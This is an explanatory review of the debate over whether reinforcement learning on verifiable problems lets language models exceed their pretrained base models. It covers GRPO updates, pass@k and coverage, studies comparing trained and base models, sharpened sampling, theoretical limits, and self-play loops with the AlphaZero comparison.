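# Whether reinforcement learning lets language models improve themselves past their pretraining

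## How language models are trained, and what the ceiling claim says

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train it in two stages. During pretraining, they run it over trillions of tokens, mostly written by people, and keep adjusting its parameters to give a higher probability to the tokens that came next in the text. The result is called a base model. During post-training, they adapt the base model for use, and since 2024 more and more of that work has been reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, the output receives a score, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

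The second stage brings large gains in mathematics and programming. Some researchers hold that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the base model already had, while others expect it to add new ones, with no obvious stopping point. The dispute matters in practice because new text for pretraining is running short. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, describes pretraining data as increasingly saturated and links this to a shift of effort into post-training. If post-training can only bring out abilities acquired in pretraining, that shift will improve models less than it seems to.

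### From predicting text to checking answers

Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token in a text. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next, and training lowers the average loss. This rewards matching the text whether or not the text is correct, so the network learns to predict both sound proofs and bad forum answers.

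To produce an answer, software samples one token from the network's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Because sampling is random, a model given the same problem a hundred times may produce a hundred different answers. A model therefore has a success rate on each problem, and much of the dispute is about how to interpret very small success rates.

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly published training recipe, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Earlier post-training relied on a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verifier, such as an answer key for mathematics, a set of tests for a program, or a proof checker for a formal proof. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the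 usual setup. The verifier returns 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and training raises the average score over a set of problems. Nobody shows the model how to solve the problems, so it has to find a solution itself before there is anything to reward.

Real pipelines are more complicated than two stages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes leading models by 2026 as the product of many rounds of training, sometimes with specialist models whose weights the developers then merge. Many experiments on the ceiling also start from a model that has already had some instruction-tuning or has learned from a stronger model's answers. In those experiments, "base" loosely means the model as it stood before the reinforcement learning under study.

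In RLVR as described so far, people still choose the problems. If the model chooses them instead, training becomes a loop in which the model proposes a problem and attempts it many times, a verifier checks the attempts, an update makes the successful ones more likely, and the updated model proposes the next problem. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), counts a process as self-improvement only if it runs without continuing human annotation or correction and each round builds on the results of the last. The definition is generous in allowing outside components such as verifiers and teacher models, since a proof checker, for example, adds information on every round that the model did not supply.

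### What a single update does

Much current RLVR uses some version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model considered as a producer of outputs. For one problem, the model writes a group of G answers, commonly 8 or 16. The verifier gives each answer a mark r of 1 or 0. Each answer then gets an advantage, which measures how it did relative to its own group:

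A = (r − m) / s

Here m is the group's average mark and s is the standard deviation of the marks. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in an answer is given that answer's advantage.

Suppose one answer in a group of 16 is correct. Then m is 1/16 and s is about 0.24, so the correct answer gets a strong push, with an advantage of about +3.9, while each of the fifteen wrong ones has an advantage of about −0.26. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the whole update (leaving aside some safeguards that practical versions add) equals s multiplied by the difference between the average correct answer and the average wrong one. With k correct answers in a group of G, s is √(k(G − k))/G. This is largest when half the answers are correct, and zero when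 all are correct or all are wrong.

The all-wrong case is the important one here. Every mark and the average are 0, so no answer did better than any other, and the problem uses computing time without contributing anything to the update.

If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance that a group of 16 answers contains at least one success is 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%. The other 98.4% of groups provide no training signal. On average, the trainer needs about 63 groups, or about a thousand answers, to get one update that points towards a solution. For a problem with a success rate of one in a million, it needs about 62,500 groups.

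Silent groups are common in practice. Bay and Yearick took 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and calculated that 44% would give no signal at a group size of 8 and 17% would still give none at 64. Many of these problems give no signal because they are too easy. The model solved 7.2% of the problems in all 64 recorded attempts and failed every attempt on 4.0%.

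Training on other problems could in principle help a model with a problem it has never solved, because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. But Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, found in a run on an 8-billion-parameter model that reward raised a problem's solve rate only after the model had sampled a success on that problem. The run was too small to support conclusions about training at the budgets of large laboratories.

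One way to get a training signal from problems the model always fails is to give it part of the solution. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, Beliaev (2026) gives the model the opening of a known solution, long enough that about half of its attempts succeed, and withdraws this help as training goes on. On hard mathematics, this roughly doubled the unaided accuracy of a 0.6-billion-parameter model compared with ordinary GRPO at the same training compute. The known solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, so the signal depended on information from outside the model being trained.

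### Pass@k, coverage and sharpening

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If the success rate on a single attempt is p and the attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The same arithmetic that governs silent groups therefore governs this measure too:

| Success rate per attempt | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
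| 1 in 10 | 10% | 81% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0016% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

The middle row shows why researchers use pass@k. The problem looks unsolvable from one attempt, but the model will probably solve it at least once in a thousand. Yue and colleagues use pass@k at large k to find the limit of what a model can solve, because they argue that averages over single attempts understate it. Pass@k measures whether a model can reach a correct answer, which is a poor guide to how useful the model is, because somebody still has to pick that answer out of the thousand. It also has a known weakness in mathematics, where flawed reasoning sometimes produces the right number.

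Coverage is how much probability a model gives to correct answers, which determines how many samples it takes to find one. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines it formally by drawing answers from the distribution that the training text represents and measuring how often the model gives an answer less than roughly 1/N of its probability in that distribution. The smaller that share, the better the coverage at N samples. The paper proves that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for drawing N answers and keeping the best to work. It also proves that training a model to predict the next token tends to produce good coverage, which explains why pretraining prepares models so well for reinforcement learning.

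The ordinary pretraining loss is a poor guide to coverage because it is an average, while coverage depends on rare answers. In a graph-reasoning experiment by Chen and colleagues, the model's fit to the data kept improving while its coverage sometimes got worse. Their theory also assumes that the training text contains good answers to the task reasonably often. They see little hope that next-token prediction will cover a task that its training data does not.

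Sharpening means moving probability onto good answers that the model could already produce with enough samples. The term comes from Huang, Block and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, tries to explain why training a model on its own outputs, with no outside feedback, often helps even though the model cannot create information it did not already contain. Their explanation is that a model may be better at judging answers than at producing them. Training on the answers it rates highly lets it produce such answers without a long search. In their work, the reward was the model's own certainty. Other researchers now also use the term for RLVR, where an outside verifier judges the answers.

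A short formula shows how far sharpening can go. Many training setups add a penalty for drifting away from the base model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write out the best result that such training could reach: the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(R/β), where R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. With rewards of 1 and 0, this multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). Choose β so that the factor is a thousand. A success rate of one in a thousand becomes a coin flip, a rate of one in a million becomes one in a thousand, and a rate of zero stays at zero. So a jump on a benchmark from almost nothing to 50% is entirely compatible with pure sharpening. (The formula describes an ideal optimum. Actual training would struggle to deliver even the second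 of those changes, because at one in a million it would almost never see a success to reward.)

### Why the ceiling has to be about sampling budgets

A precise version of the ceiling claim is that reinforcement learning of this kind can never produce an answer outside the base model's support, which is the set of answers the base model gives a probability above zero. This is true because the training cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. But it rules out almost no answers, since almost all of them are already in the base model's support.

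The reason is the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. It exponentiates each score, and the exponential of a finite number is never zero. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that every token therefore has positive probability, and so does every finite string that the generation rules permit, unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, gives some probability to every correct short proof. So would a program that picked tokens at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that program would produce a particular 1,000-token solution about once in 10^5000 tries. Yue and colleagues concede that for an astronomically large k, random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution.

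The elicitation ceiling is the claim that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond what its base model could already produce within a realistic number of samples. Li and Liu call what a model can practically produce on a finite budget its "accessible support", and they reserve "capability creation" for training that enlarges it.

This repairs the claim, but the verdict now depends on how many attempts the base model gets. Suppose reinforcement learning makes the model solve the one-in-a-thousand problem every time. Yang counts a problem as new territory when the base model finishes eight attempts and gets all of them wrong, which would happen here more than 99% of the time. With 1,024 attempts, one of the budgets that Yue and colleagues use, the base model would find a solution about 64% of the time, and the same gain between the same two models would probably count as sharpening.

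The length allowed for each attempt is also a budget. Yang compared 20 released models with the ones they started from and found that, under tight length limits, most of the change in score came from whether the model finished its answer within the limit. With more room, the starting models closed most of that gap without further training. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sensibly treats the training recipe and the range of budgets as part of the claim. A ceiling is hard to test unless the claim specifies a number of samples. If one has to pick a number, the most natural choice is roughly how many samples a training run could draw, since a solution too rare to turn up in training never earns a reward.

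### The human-data limit is something else

The elicitation ceiling, which compares a model with an earlier version of itself, is different from the human-data limit, though people often confuse them. The human-data limit is the supposed rule that a model trained on human text cannot exceed what humans know or can do. A system could pass either one without passing the other. Yang, Xerri and colleagues say people worry about the human-data limit because expert data is scarce and expensive, and because human supervision may stop being informative once a model is as good as its supervisors.

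A model can pass the ceiling without passing any human limit. One example is BoxNet, a puzzle about moving boxes to their targets, which a patient person could solve with a pencil. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics raised one Qwen3 model's pass@1024 on BoxNet from 34% to 51%. The trained model therefore solved puzzles that its base had missed in 1,024 attempts. More often in the same study, pass@1024 fell after training.

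In the opposite case, a hypothetical base model would write a correct proof of some unproved theorem once in every 500 attempts, and a proof checker would identify it. This new theorem would be consistent with the ceiling claim, because the base model produced the proof within an ordinary budget and without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning that made the model produce the proof every time would be a clear example of sharpening. A model trained on human text can produce something new by combining the work of authors who never read each other. So a discovery that is new to humanity does not by itself refute the ceiling claim, and a model's staying below human level is no evidence for it.

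### How much the claim is supposed to cover

The ceiling claim comes in several versions, the most modest of which covers one training run with present methods. *DeepSeekMath* suggested this version in 2024, when it reported that reinforcement learning had improved the model's majority vote over many answers but not its pass@k. Yue and colleagues later ran pass@k experiments across several model families and concluded that the base model bounds what current RLVR can reach. They did not claim that this must always hold, and they named longer training, better exploration and interaction with an environment over many turns as possible ways past the limit.

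A stronger version of the claim is that the ceiling holds for any number of rounds. This does not follow from the one-run claim, because every round starts from a new model. Suppose a first run lifts the success rate on some problem from one in a million to one in a thousand, perhaps as a side effect of practice on easier problems. Under most limits on the number of samples, the problem is still out of reach or barely within it. But the next run can now find successes and reward them, and by the end the model reliably solves a problem that the original base model would not have solved in any practical number of samples. Defending the stronger claim therefore requires a further argument about loops in general. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) presents the claim as a law, "No loop creates capability; every gain is imported," but for now it is a conjecture. It is also weaker than it appears, because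 if whatever the verifier supplies counts as an import, a loop with a good verifier may keep importing capability for a very long time.

The strongest version of the claim covers any process that includes AI research, which can replace the base model. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that if a system's quality has a fixed maximum, its total future gains cannot exceed its distance from that maximum, so the gains must eventually shrink towards nothing. For a system that keeps its weights and rewrites only its scaffold (the prompts, tools and control software around the model), the weights set the maximum. Exceeding it takes new weights or a new architecture, which AI research produces. A ceiling that belongs to one base model therefore cannot establish the strongest version. Its defenders would have to show that the research itself stalls for lack of ideas, experiments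 or computing power. This version bears most directly on an intelligence explosion, a rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability driven by AI systems doing AI research.

Researchers hold roughly four positions. Some think reinforcement learning stays within what pretraining supplied, so a model training on its own problems will level off near what its base model could reach with many samples. Others expect self-play with a reliable verifier to take language models beyond human data, as self-play did for AlphaZero in board games. A third group accepts that a single run may mostly sharpen what the model can already do, but argues that each round starts from a better model than the last, so the ceiling rises. A fourth group thinks the ceiling on any one model hardly matters, because automated researchers can get past it by building better models, data and training methods.

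## The case that reinforcement learning stays within what pretraining supplied

Yue and colleagues compared models trained with RLVR to their base models by counting how many of the same problems each could solve in k attempts. With one attempt, the trained models solved far more problems. With hundreds of attempts, the base models usually caught up and often solved more. If RLVR had taught the models to solve new kinds of problems, they should have stayed ahead no matter how many attempts the base models got.

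### Where the curves cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Most of the trained versions were trained with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The test benchmarks ranged in difficulty from GSM8K to AIME 2024, thirty problems from an American contest for strong secondary-school students. The models had 128 attempts per problem on most of the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on the small, hard ones. Base and trained models had the same prompt and limit of 16,384 tokens per answer.

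The curves typically crossed at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level quantitative questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. Stronger training recipes gave the same pattern on AIME, where an RL-trained model that began nearly 30 points ahead eventually fell behind as attempts increased. Programming problems and problems with images produced similar curves.

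The problems solved before and after reinforcement learning also largely overlap. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about fifty programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

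Yue and colleagues also used perplexity to measure how unusual the trained model's reasoning was under the base model. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability, on average, to each token of a text. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, in the range of the base model's own most typical answers. This is the weakest part of their evidence, because two problems are very few and an average over thousands of tokens can hide a few unlikely tokens on which the whole solution depends.

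The contrast with distillation is more persuasive. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger teacher. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored well above its base model at every k, so the model could clearly learn more than reinforcement learning had taught it. But DeepSeek-R1 itself got much of its skill from reinforcement learning on a far larger base model. The contrast therefore suggests that a small model finds little by its own sampling, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning never finds anything new.

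Yue and colleagues argue that pretraining both enables this kind of learning and limits it. A model that started from random tokens would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining makes rewards attainable by concentrating the model's attempts on sensible text. But attempts far from what pretraining made likely are usually nonsense, so the verifier marks them wrong and the update makes them even rarer. Yue and colleagues contrast this with Go programs, which can start from random play because the game offers far fewer choices.

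### What training keeps, gains and loses

Wu and colleagues compared results question by question, recording whether a model solved each question at least once before training and at least once after. They allowed up to 8,192 attempts in mathematics and 16,384 on some puzzles. They mainly studied ProRL, a series of 1.5-billion-parameter models whose developers trained them for an unusually long time and took special measures to keep them exploring. Among small open models, ProRL was a good candidate for showing new abilities.

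The second version of ProRL still solved 2,388 of the questions its starting model could solve, but lost 175 and gained 48. Neither model solved the other 793. Across six models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the trained models still solved between 93% and 99% of the questions their starting models could solve, and new questions made up at most 2% of the trained models' successes. Sampling the same model twice would also produce some gains and losses by chance, but in roughly equal numbers.

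Reliability still improved greatly. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL got 96% of first attempts right, against 12% for its starting model, but both models solved every instance when given 2,048 attempts, which is almost a textbook case of sharpening. On a puzzle about counting legs, training raised first-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% of instances and the trained model 30%.

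Losing the ability to solve old problems is a separate failure from not learning to solve new ones, and it may be easier to fix. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the losses to problems the base model rarely solves. Training groups seldom include these rare successes, so nothing preserves them when updates from other problems change the model. Zhou keeps the model close to its base on those problems and sharpens only where the base model succeeds often enough. On a set of olympiad-level problems, this improved both single-attempt accuracy and coverage compared with ordinary GRPO.

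Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, proved that reinforcement learning can make a model's best answer less likely even without bad luck in sampling. They constructed a problem on which the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six, and applied REINFORCE, the basic algorithm underlying GRPO, with exact rather than sampled updates. The average reward rises throughout, but the probability of the best answer first falls almost to zero and takes exponentially many steps to recover. They call this coverage collapse. The example has to involve partial credit, because with only right-or-wrong marks on one problem, the average reward is the probability of a right answer. A penalty for drifting from the base model doesn't prevent the collapse, but repeatedly resetting the penalty's reference point to the latest model mitigates it.

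Shrinking coverage therefore looks at least partly like a defect of current algorithms. The trained models also learned to solve few new problems, and this part of the case holds up better.

### Getting similar gains without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, it should be possible to sharpen the base model directly, without the training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They raise the base model's probability for each complete answer to the fourth power, then rescale the probabilities to add up to one. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. The procedure uses no verifier, only the probabilities that the base model already assigns.

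This differs from lowering the temperature, a common setting that sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model has four possible answers. One begins with opening A and has probability 0.4, and the other three begin with opening B and have probability 0.2 each. The model therefore opens with B 60% of the time. Raising the probabilities of the two openings to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to one increases B's share to 84%. Doing the same to whole answers compares 0.4⁴ for A with 3 × 0.2⁴ for B, which gives A 84% instead. The method favours openings with one strong continuation over openings with many weak ones.

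Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the sharpened distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard sampling method in statistics. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The software then picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it. The software compares the fourth powers of the two versions' probabilities, correcting for how likely the model is to propose each version. It always keeps the new version if the comparison favours it, and otherwise keeps it with a probability that falls as the comparison gets worse. After ten such rewrites, the model adds another block and the process continues on the longer text.

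The table gives some of their results as the percentage of problems answered correctly, with one final answer per problem. MATH500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH, HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The GRPO models had trained only on MATH.

| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Sharpened sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
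| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Sharpened sampling raised the Qwen model's MATH500 score by 25 points, compared with 29 for GRPO. It also avoided GRPO's loss of variety, since its pass@k was higher than GRPO's at every k above one. However, it used about nine times as many tokens per answer.

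However, low temperature alone accounts for 19 of those 25 points, which means much of the apparent gain from training came from comparing it with an unfavourable sampling setting. The Phi comparison is weak evidence, because GRPO barely improved that model at mathematics and made it worse at programming.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues ran a harder test in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning on competition problems and compared it with sharpened sampling from the same base model. On MATH500, sharpened sampling raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On AIME problems, reinforcement learning raised the score from 10.0% to 19.3%, while sharpened sampling brought no consistent gain. A better sampler might narrow the gap. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title as Karan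 and Du's paper, reports improvements from starting the rewrites at points where the model is uncertain. So far, though, favoring outputs that already have high probability under the base model has not reproduced the gains from training with a verifier on hard problems.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for where the gain comes from. They let the base model write each answer but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed. This changed about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain on AIME. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain.

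Supporters of this view can fairly point out that the base model still wrote 96% of the text, but it would usually not have chosen the other 4%. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same opening but used the base model's top token at those positions, accuracy reached only 14.7%, against 18.4% with the trained model's tokens. The result also shows why perplexity is a poor test of novelty, since replacing one token in twenty-five can greatly change an answer while barely affecting the average across tokens.

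### A theorem about the cost of going further

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) studied what reinforcement learning can achieve in a simplified model of a language model. Each problem has exactly one correct answer, a string of N tokens with k options for each, and the verifier marks only whole answers. Training adjusts only the network's last layer. They assume that some setting of that layer would prefer every correct next token by a margin γ, so a perfect solution exists, and they ask how many attempts it takes to find one.

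Consider the problems on which the base model gives the correct answer with probability at least α. A variant of policy gradient, the family of methods to which GRPO belongs, can raise that probability to 1 − ε with a number of verifier calls that grows roughly as

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

When the success rate α is one in a thousand, 1/α is a thousand, which is manageable. The computation required stays polynomial in the answer's length as long as α does not shrink exponentially with that length.

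Reducing the overall error on a set of problems to ε takes a number of verifier calls inversely proportional to the likelihood quantile at ε. If the problems are ordered by the probability the base model gives each correct answer, from lowest to highest, this quantile is the probability found a fraction ε of the way through the list. For example, if the quantile at 5% is one in a thousand, the base model gives the correct answer at least that often on 95% of the problems.

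If the base model does no better than chance on the hardest 5% of problems, the quantile there is 1/kᴺ, and the number of calls to the base model needed to get the error below 5% grows as kᴺ. With k = 10 options per token and answers of N = 20 tokens, that is 10²⁰ calls. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved that, in the worst case, no algorithm that has only the base model and marks for whole answers can do substantially better. More pretraining can lift the quantile above chance at a given ε, but this can take about as many examples as pretraining alone needs to reach an error of ε, which leaves reinforcement learning little to add.

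The barrier disappears if the verifier checks every step. The model can then try options for the first token until one passes, move on to the second, and so on. The worst-case number of calls falls from about kᴺ to about k times N, or 200 in the example, before the factor for the margin. But a verifier that can detect whether each step lies on the path to the answer practically contains the answer. A proof checker, by contrast, can confirm that a step is valid without showing that it leads toward the answer.

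The theorem gives the view a precise mechanism, but it doesn't predict that any particular training run will stall. Real problems often have many correct solutions, and training usually changes the whole network. Practice on easy problems may also teach a method that harder ones need, and the theorem's worst case leaves out such helpful relations between problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports moving past the base model's limit by adding structure of that kind.

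### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of answering a given problem correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts. Luck could therefore explain some of the base models' catching up in mathematics when they are allowed many attempts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, tried to exclude correct answers reached by luck. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning that leads to it) are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by a method called DAPO. Yue and colleagues had seen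 the base model overtake the trained one in this pair, but under the stricter measure the trained model stayed ahead at every K up to 1,024.

They also proved that GRPO tends to make sound reasoning more common even though the verifier checks only the answer. The proof relies on the plausible assumption that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. Neither result shows that the sound reasoning is new, because the base model might also produce it, but too rarely to appear in 1,024 attempts.

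To check whether the base model's correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read its successful answers to the hardest problems. It had produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, and for 5 of 6 in AIME after they excluded an ambiguous case. Those samples are small, but the programming results are stronger evidence. The base models caught up with the RL-trained models there too, and a lucky guess rarely passes a full set of tests. Luck probably inflates the base models' scores in mathematics, but it can't explain the whole pattern.

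### Small models, short runs and nearly solved benchmarks

The models in these studies had at most 32 billion parameters, and most had far fewer. Many of the training runs were also short. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that training first concentrates on answers that are already likely and only later begins to make rare ones more likely. If so, a short run would narrow the model's range of answers and end before that range could expand.

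The published checkpoints give only limited support to the idea that longer training extends what a model can solve. In a 450-step run by Yue and colleagues, accuracy kept rising, but pass@256 on held-out problems fell from 69.1% for the base model to 63.9%. In a 300-step run by Wu and colleagues, pass@256 on olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. The second version of ProRL, which had more training than the first, gained 48 questions, up from 36, but lost 175, up from 163. Longer training does seem to gain more questions, though slowly at this scale. These runs are weak evidence about training with far more computing power.

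A subtler problem is that some benchmarks leave little room for improvement. Yue and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter base model already solved 96.2% of MATH500 when given 256 attempts, so a trained model could solve at most 19 more problems but as many as 481 fewer. The models trained with each of the six reinforcement-learning algorithms they tested solved between one and six more problems than the base model.

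Wu and colleagues' counts need the same correction. In mathematics, the second version of ProRL gained 9 questions and lost 62, but its starting model had already solved 1,411 of the 1,547 questions, leaving only 136 to gain. ProRL therefore gained 6.6% of those 136 and lost 4.4% of the 1,411. Outside mathematics, where there was more room to improve, it gained 5.5% and lost 9.8%. The corrected figures are still unfavourable to the trained model overall, but much less so than the raw counts.

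Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, built a benchmark to remove this problem. They started with 53,682 school-competition problems, filtered out unclear questions and answers that software tends to misgrade, and kept a sample of the problems that one 7-billion-parameter model had failed 16 times. They then required a stronger model to reproduce the official answer, so that a problem with a wrong official answer would not be mistaken for a hard one. They drew 1,024 answers per problem from each of a wide range of open models with up to 8 billion parameters. On 181 problems, at least one model gave no correct answer, and on 41 of those, no base model gave one. The researchers rated the problems as not especially difficult for people, with a median of 4 out of 10.

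For each of these base models, the benchmark consists of problems that the model failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. Any problem that its trained version solves in 1,024 attempts therefore counts as an expansion.

| Trained model | Method | Problems its base model had failed | Share it solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | reinforcement learning | 115 | 5% |
| ProRL, first version | reinforcement learning | 115 | 8% |
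| ProRL, second version | reinforcement learning | 115 | 10% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | reinforcement learning | 99 | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | distillation | 112 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | distillation | 116 | 66% |

Even the low figures may overstate what reinforcement learning adds. A base model that solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts, on average, will fail 1,024 times in a row about 60% of the time, and would then have a 40% chance of succeeding in the next 1,024. Some of the problems counted as expansions are probably ones the base model would have solved in a second set of attempts. The comparison with distillation is also uncontrolled, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge, because the models differ in more than the training method.

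Still, the large gap suggests that small networks can learn to solve many of these problems from demonstrations, but seldom learn to do so through current reinforcement learning alone. Skywork's 21% complicates the view, since its developers had used a higher sampling temperature and other measures to encourage exploration. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle may be exploration rather than an inability of the base models to learn.

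The Qwen3-8B result also weakens Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's practical check of their theorem. They estimated likelihood quantiles on MATH500 for the same model and its base, found that the quantiles were zero for both on the hardest problems, and concluded that post-training had not improved the model beyond its base. On MATH-Beyond, however, that model solved two-thirds of the problems its base had failed. MATH500 was nearly solved, so it had too few suitable problems left to reveal the difference.

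### From one run to a loop

Even if a training run mostly sharpens what the base model can already do, the result can be impressive. If a task takes 20 correct steps in a row and the base model has an even chance of getting each one right, it will complete the task about once in a million attempts. Training that makes each step reliable makes the whole task reliable, even though the base model would have seemed incapable of it.

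People who expect repeated self-training to stall can accept all of this but argue that such a gain comes only once. When the model reliably performs every step it knows, further rounds have no unreliable steps left to improve. The model can then complete long tasks made of familiar steps, but it is no closer to completing a task that needs a step the base model never takes.

A deeper version of the argument distinguishes a network from the procedure it has learned. A network that has learned to add still gives "Tuesday" a tiny probability after "2 + 2 =", but only because the softmax never outputs zero. The addition procedure itself would never produce that answer. Similarly, repeated sampling from a language model may at first turn up unlikely lines of reasoning that its learned procedure can produce, but beyond some number of samples, it may add only accidents of the softmax. If so, reinforcement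 learning can select the best of that reasoning, but it can't build on the accidents, because they almost never earn a reward.

Repeated rounds of training may also leave the model with fewer problems it can learn from. In each round, the model produced by the previous round generates the attempts, and in self-play it also generates the problems. ProRL's starting model solved 2,563 of Wu and colleagues' questions at least once, while the second trained version solved 2,436. Another run of the same kind would start with fewer problems on which the model could earn a reward. People who hold this view therefore expect reliability to rise quickly under self-play and then level off.

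The narrowing is the easiest part of this argument to answer, since Zhou's anchoring and Huang and colleagues' resets both counteract it. The harder question is whether the model can build on the few problems that training does add, since the next round starts from the changed model. Skywork solved 21 problems that its base model had failed 1,024 times. If learning those 21 brings further problems within sampling range, the expected plateau keeps moving. Otherwise, the loop stalls much as the holders of this view predict.

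## The case that self-play can leave human data behind, as AlphaZero did

In board games, programs kept improving through self-play until they were far stronger than any human player. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, began by moving at random and trained without any human games, yet within hours it was stronger than a world-champion chess program. Some researchers expect language models to improve in the same way. Whether they will depends on why AlphaZero kept improving and how much of that explanation holds outside board games.

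### From human games to none

DeepMind's first Go program, AlphaGo, learned from people. It had a policy network, which gave a probability for each possible move, and a value network, which estimated who would win. DeepMind trained the policy network to predict human experts' moves, then improved it by reinforcement learning on games against its own earlier versions. The value network learned to predict the winners of games that the policy network played against itself. During a match, AlphaGo combined both networks with a tree search, which examines possible continuations before choosing a move. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* reported that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs and beat the European champion 5–0. A later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

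Reinforcement learning seems to have reduced variety even in AlphaGo, as it later did in language models. *Planning in LLMs*, an essay that compares the two, points out that after reinforcement learning, AlphaGo's policy network won 85% of its games against a strong search program without doing any search itself. But the finished AlphaGo played better with the earlier network, trained only to imitate people. DeepMind's researchers suspected that this was because people consider a range of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

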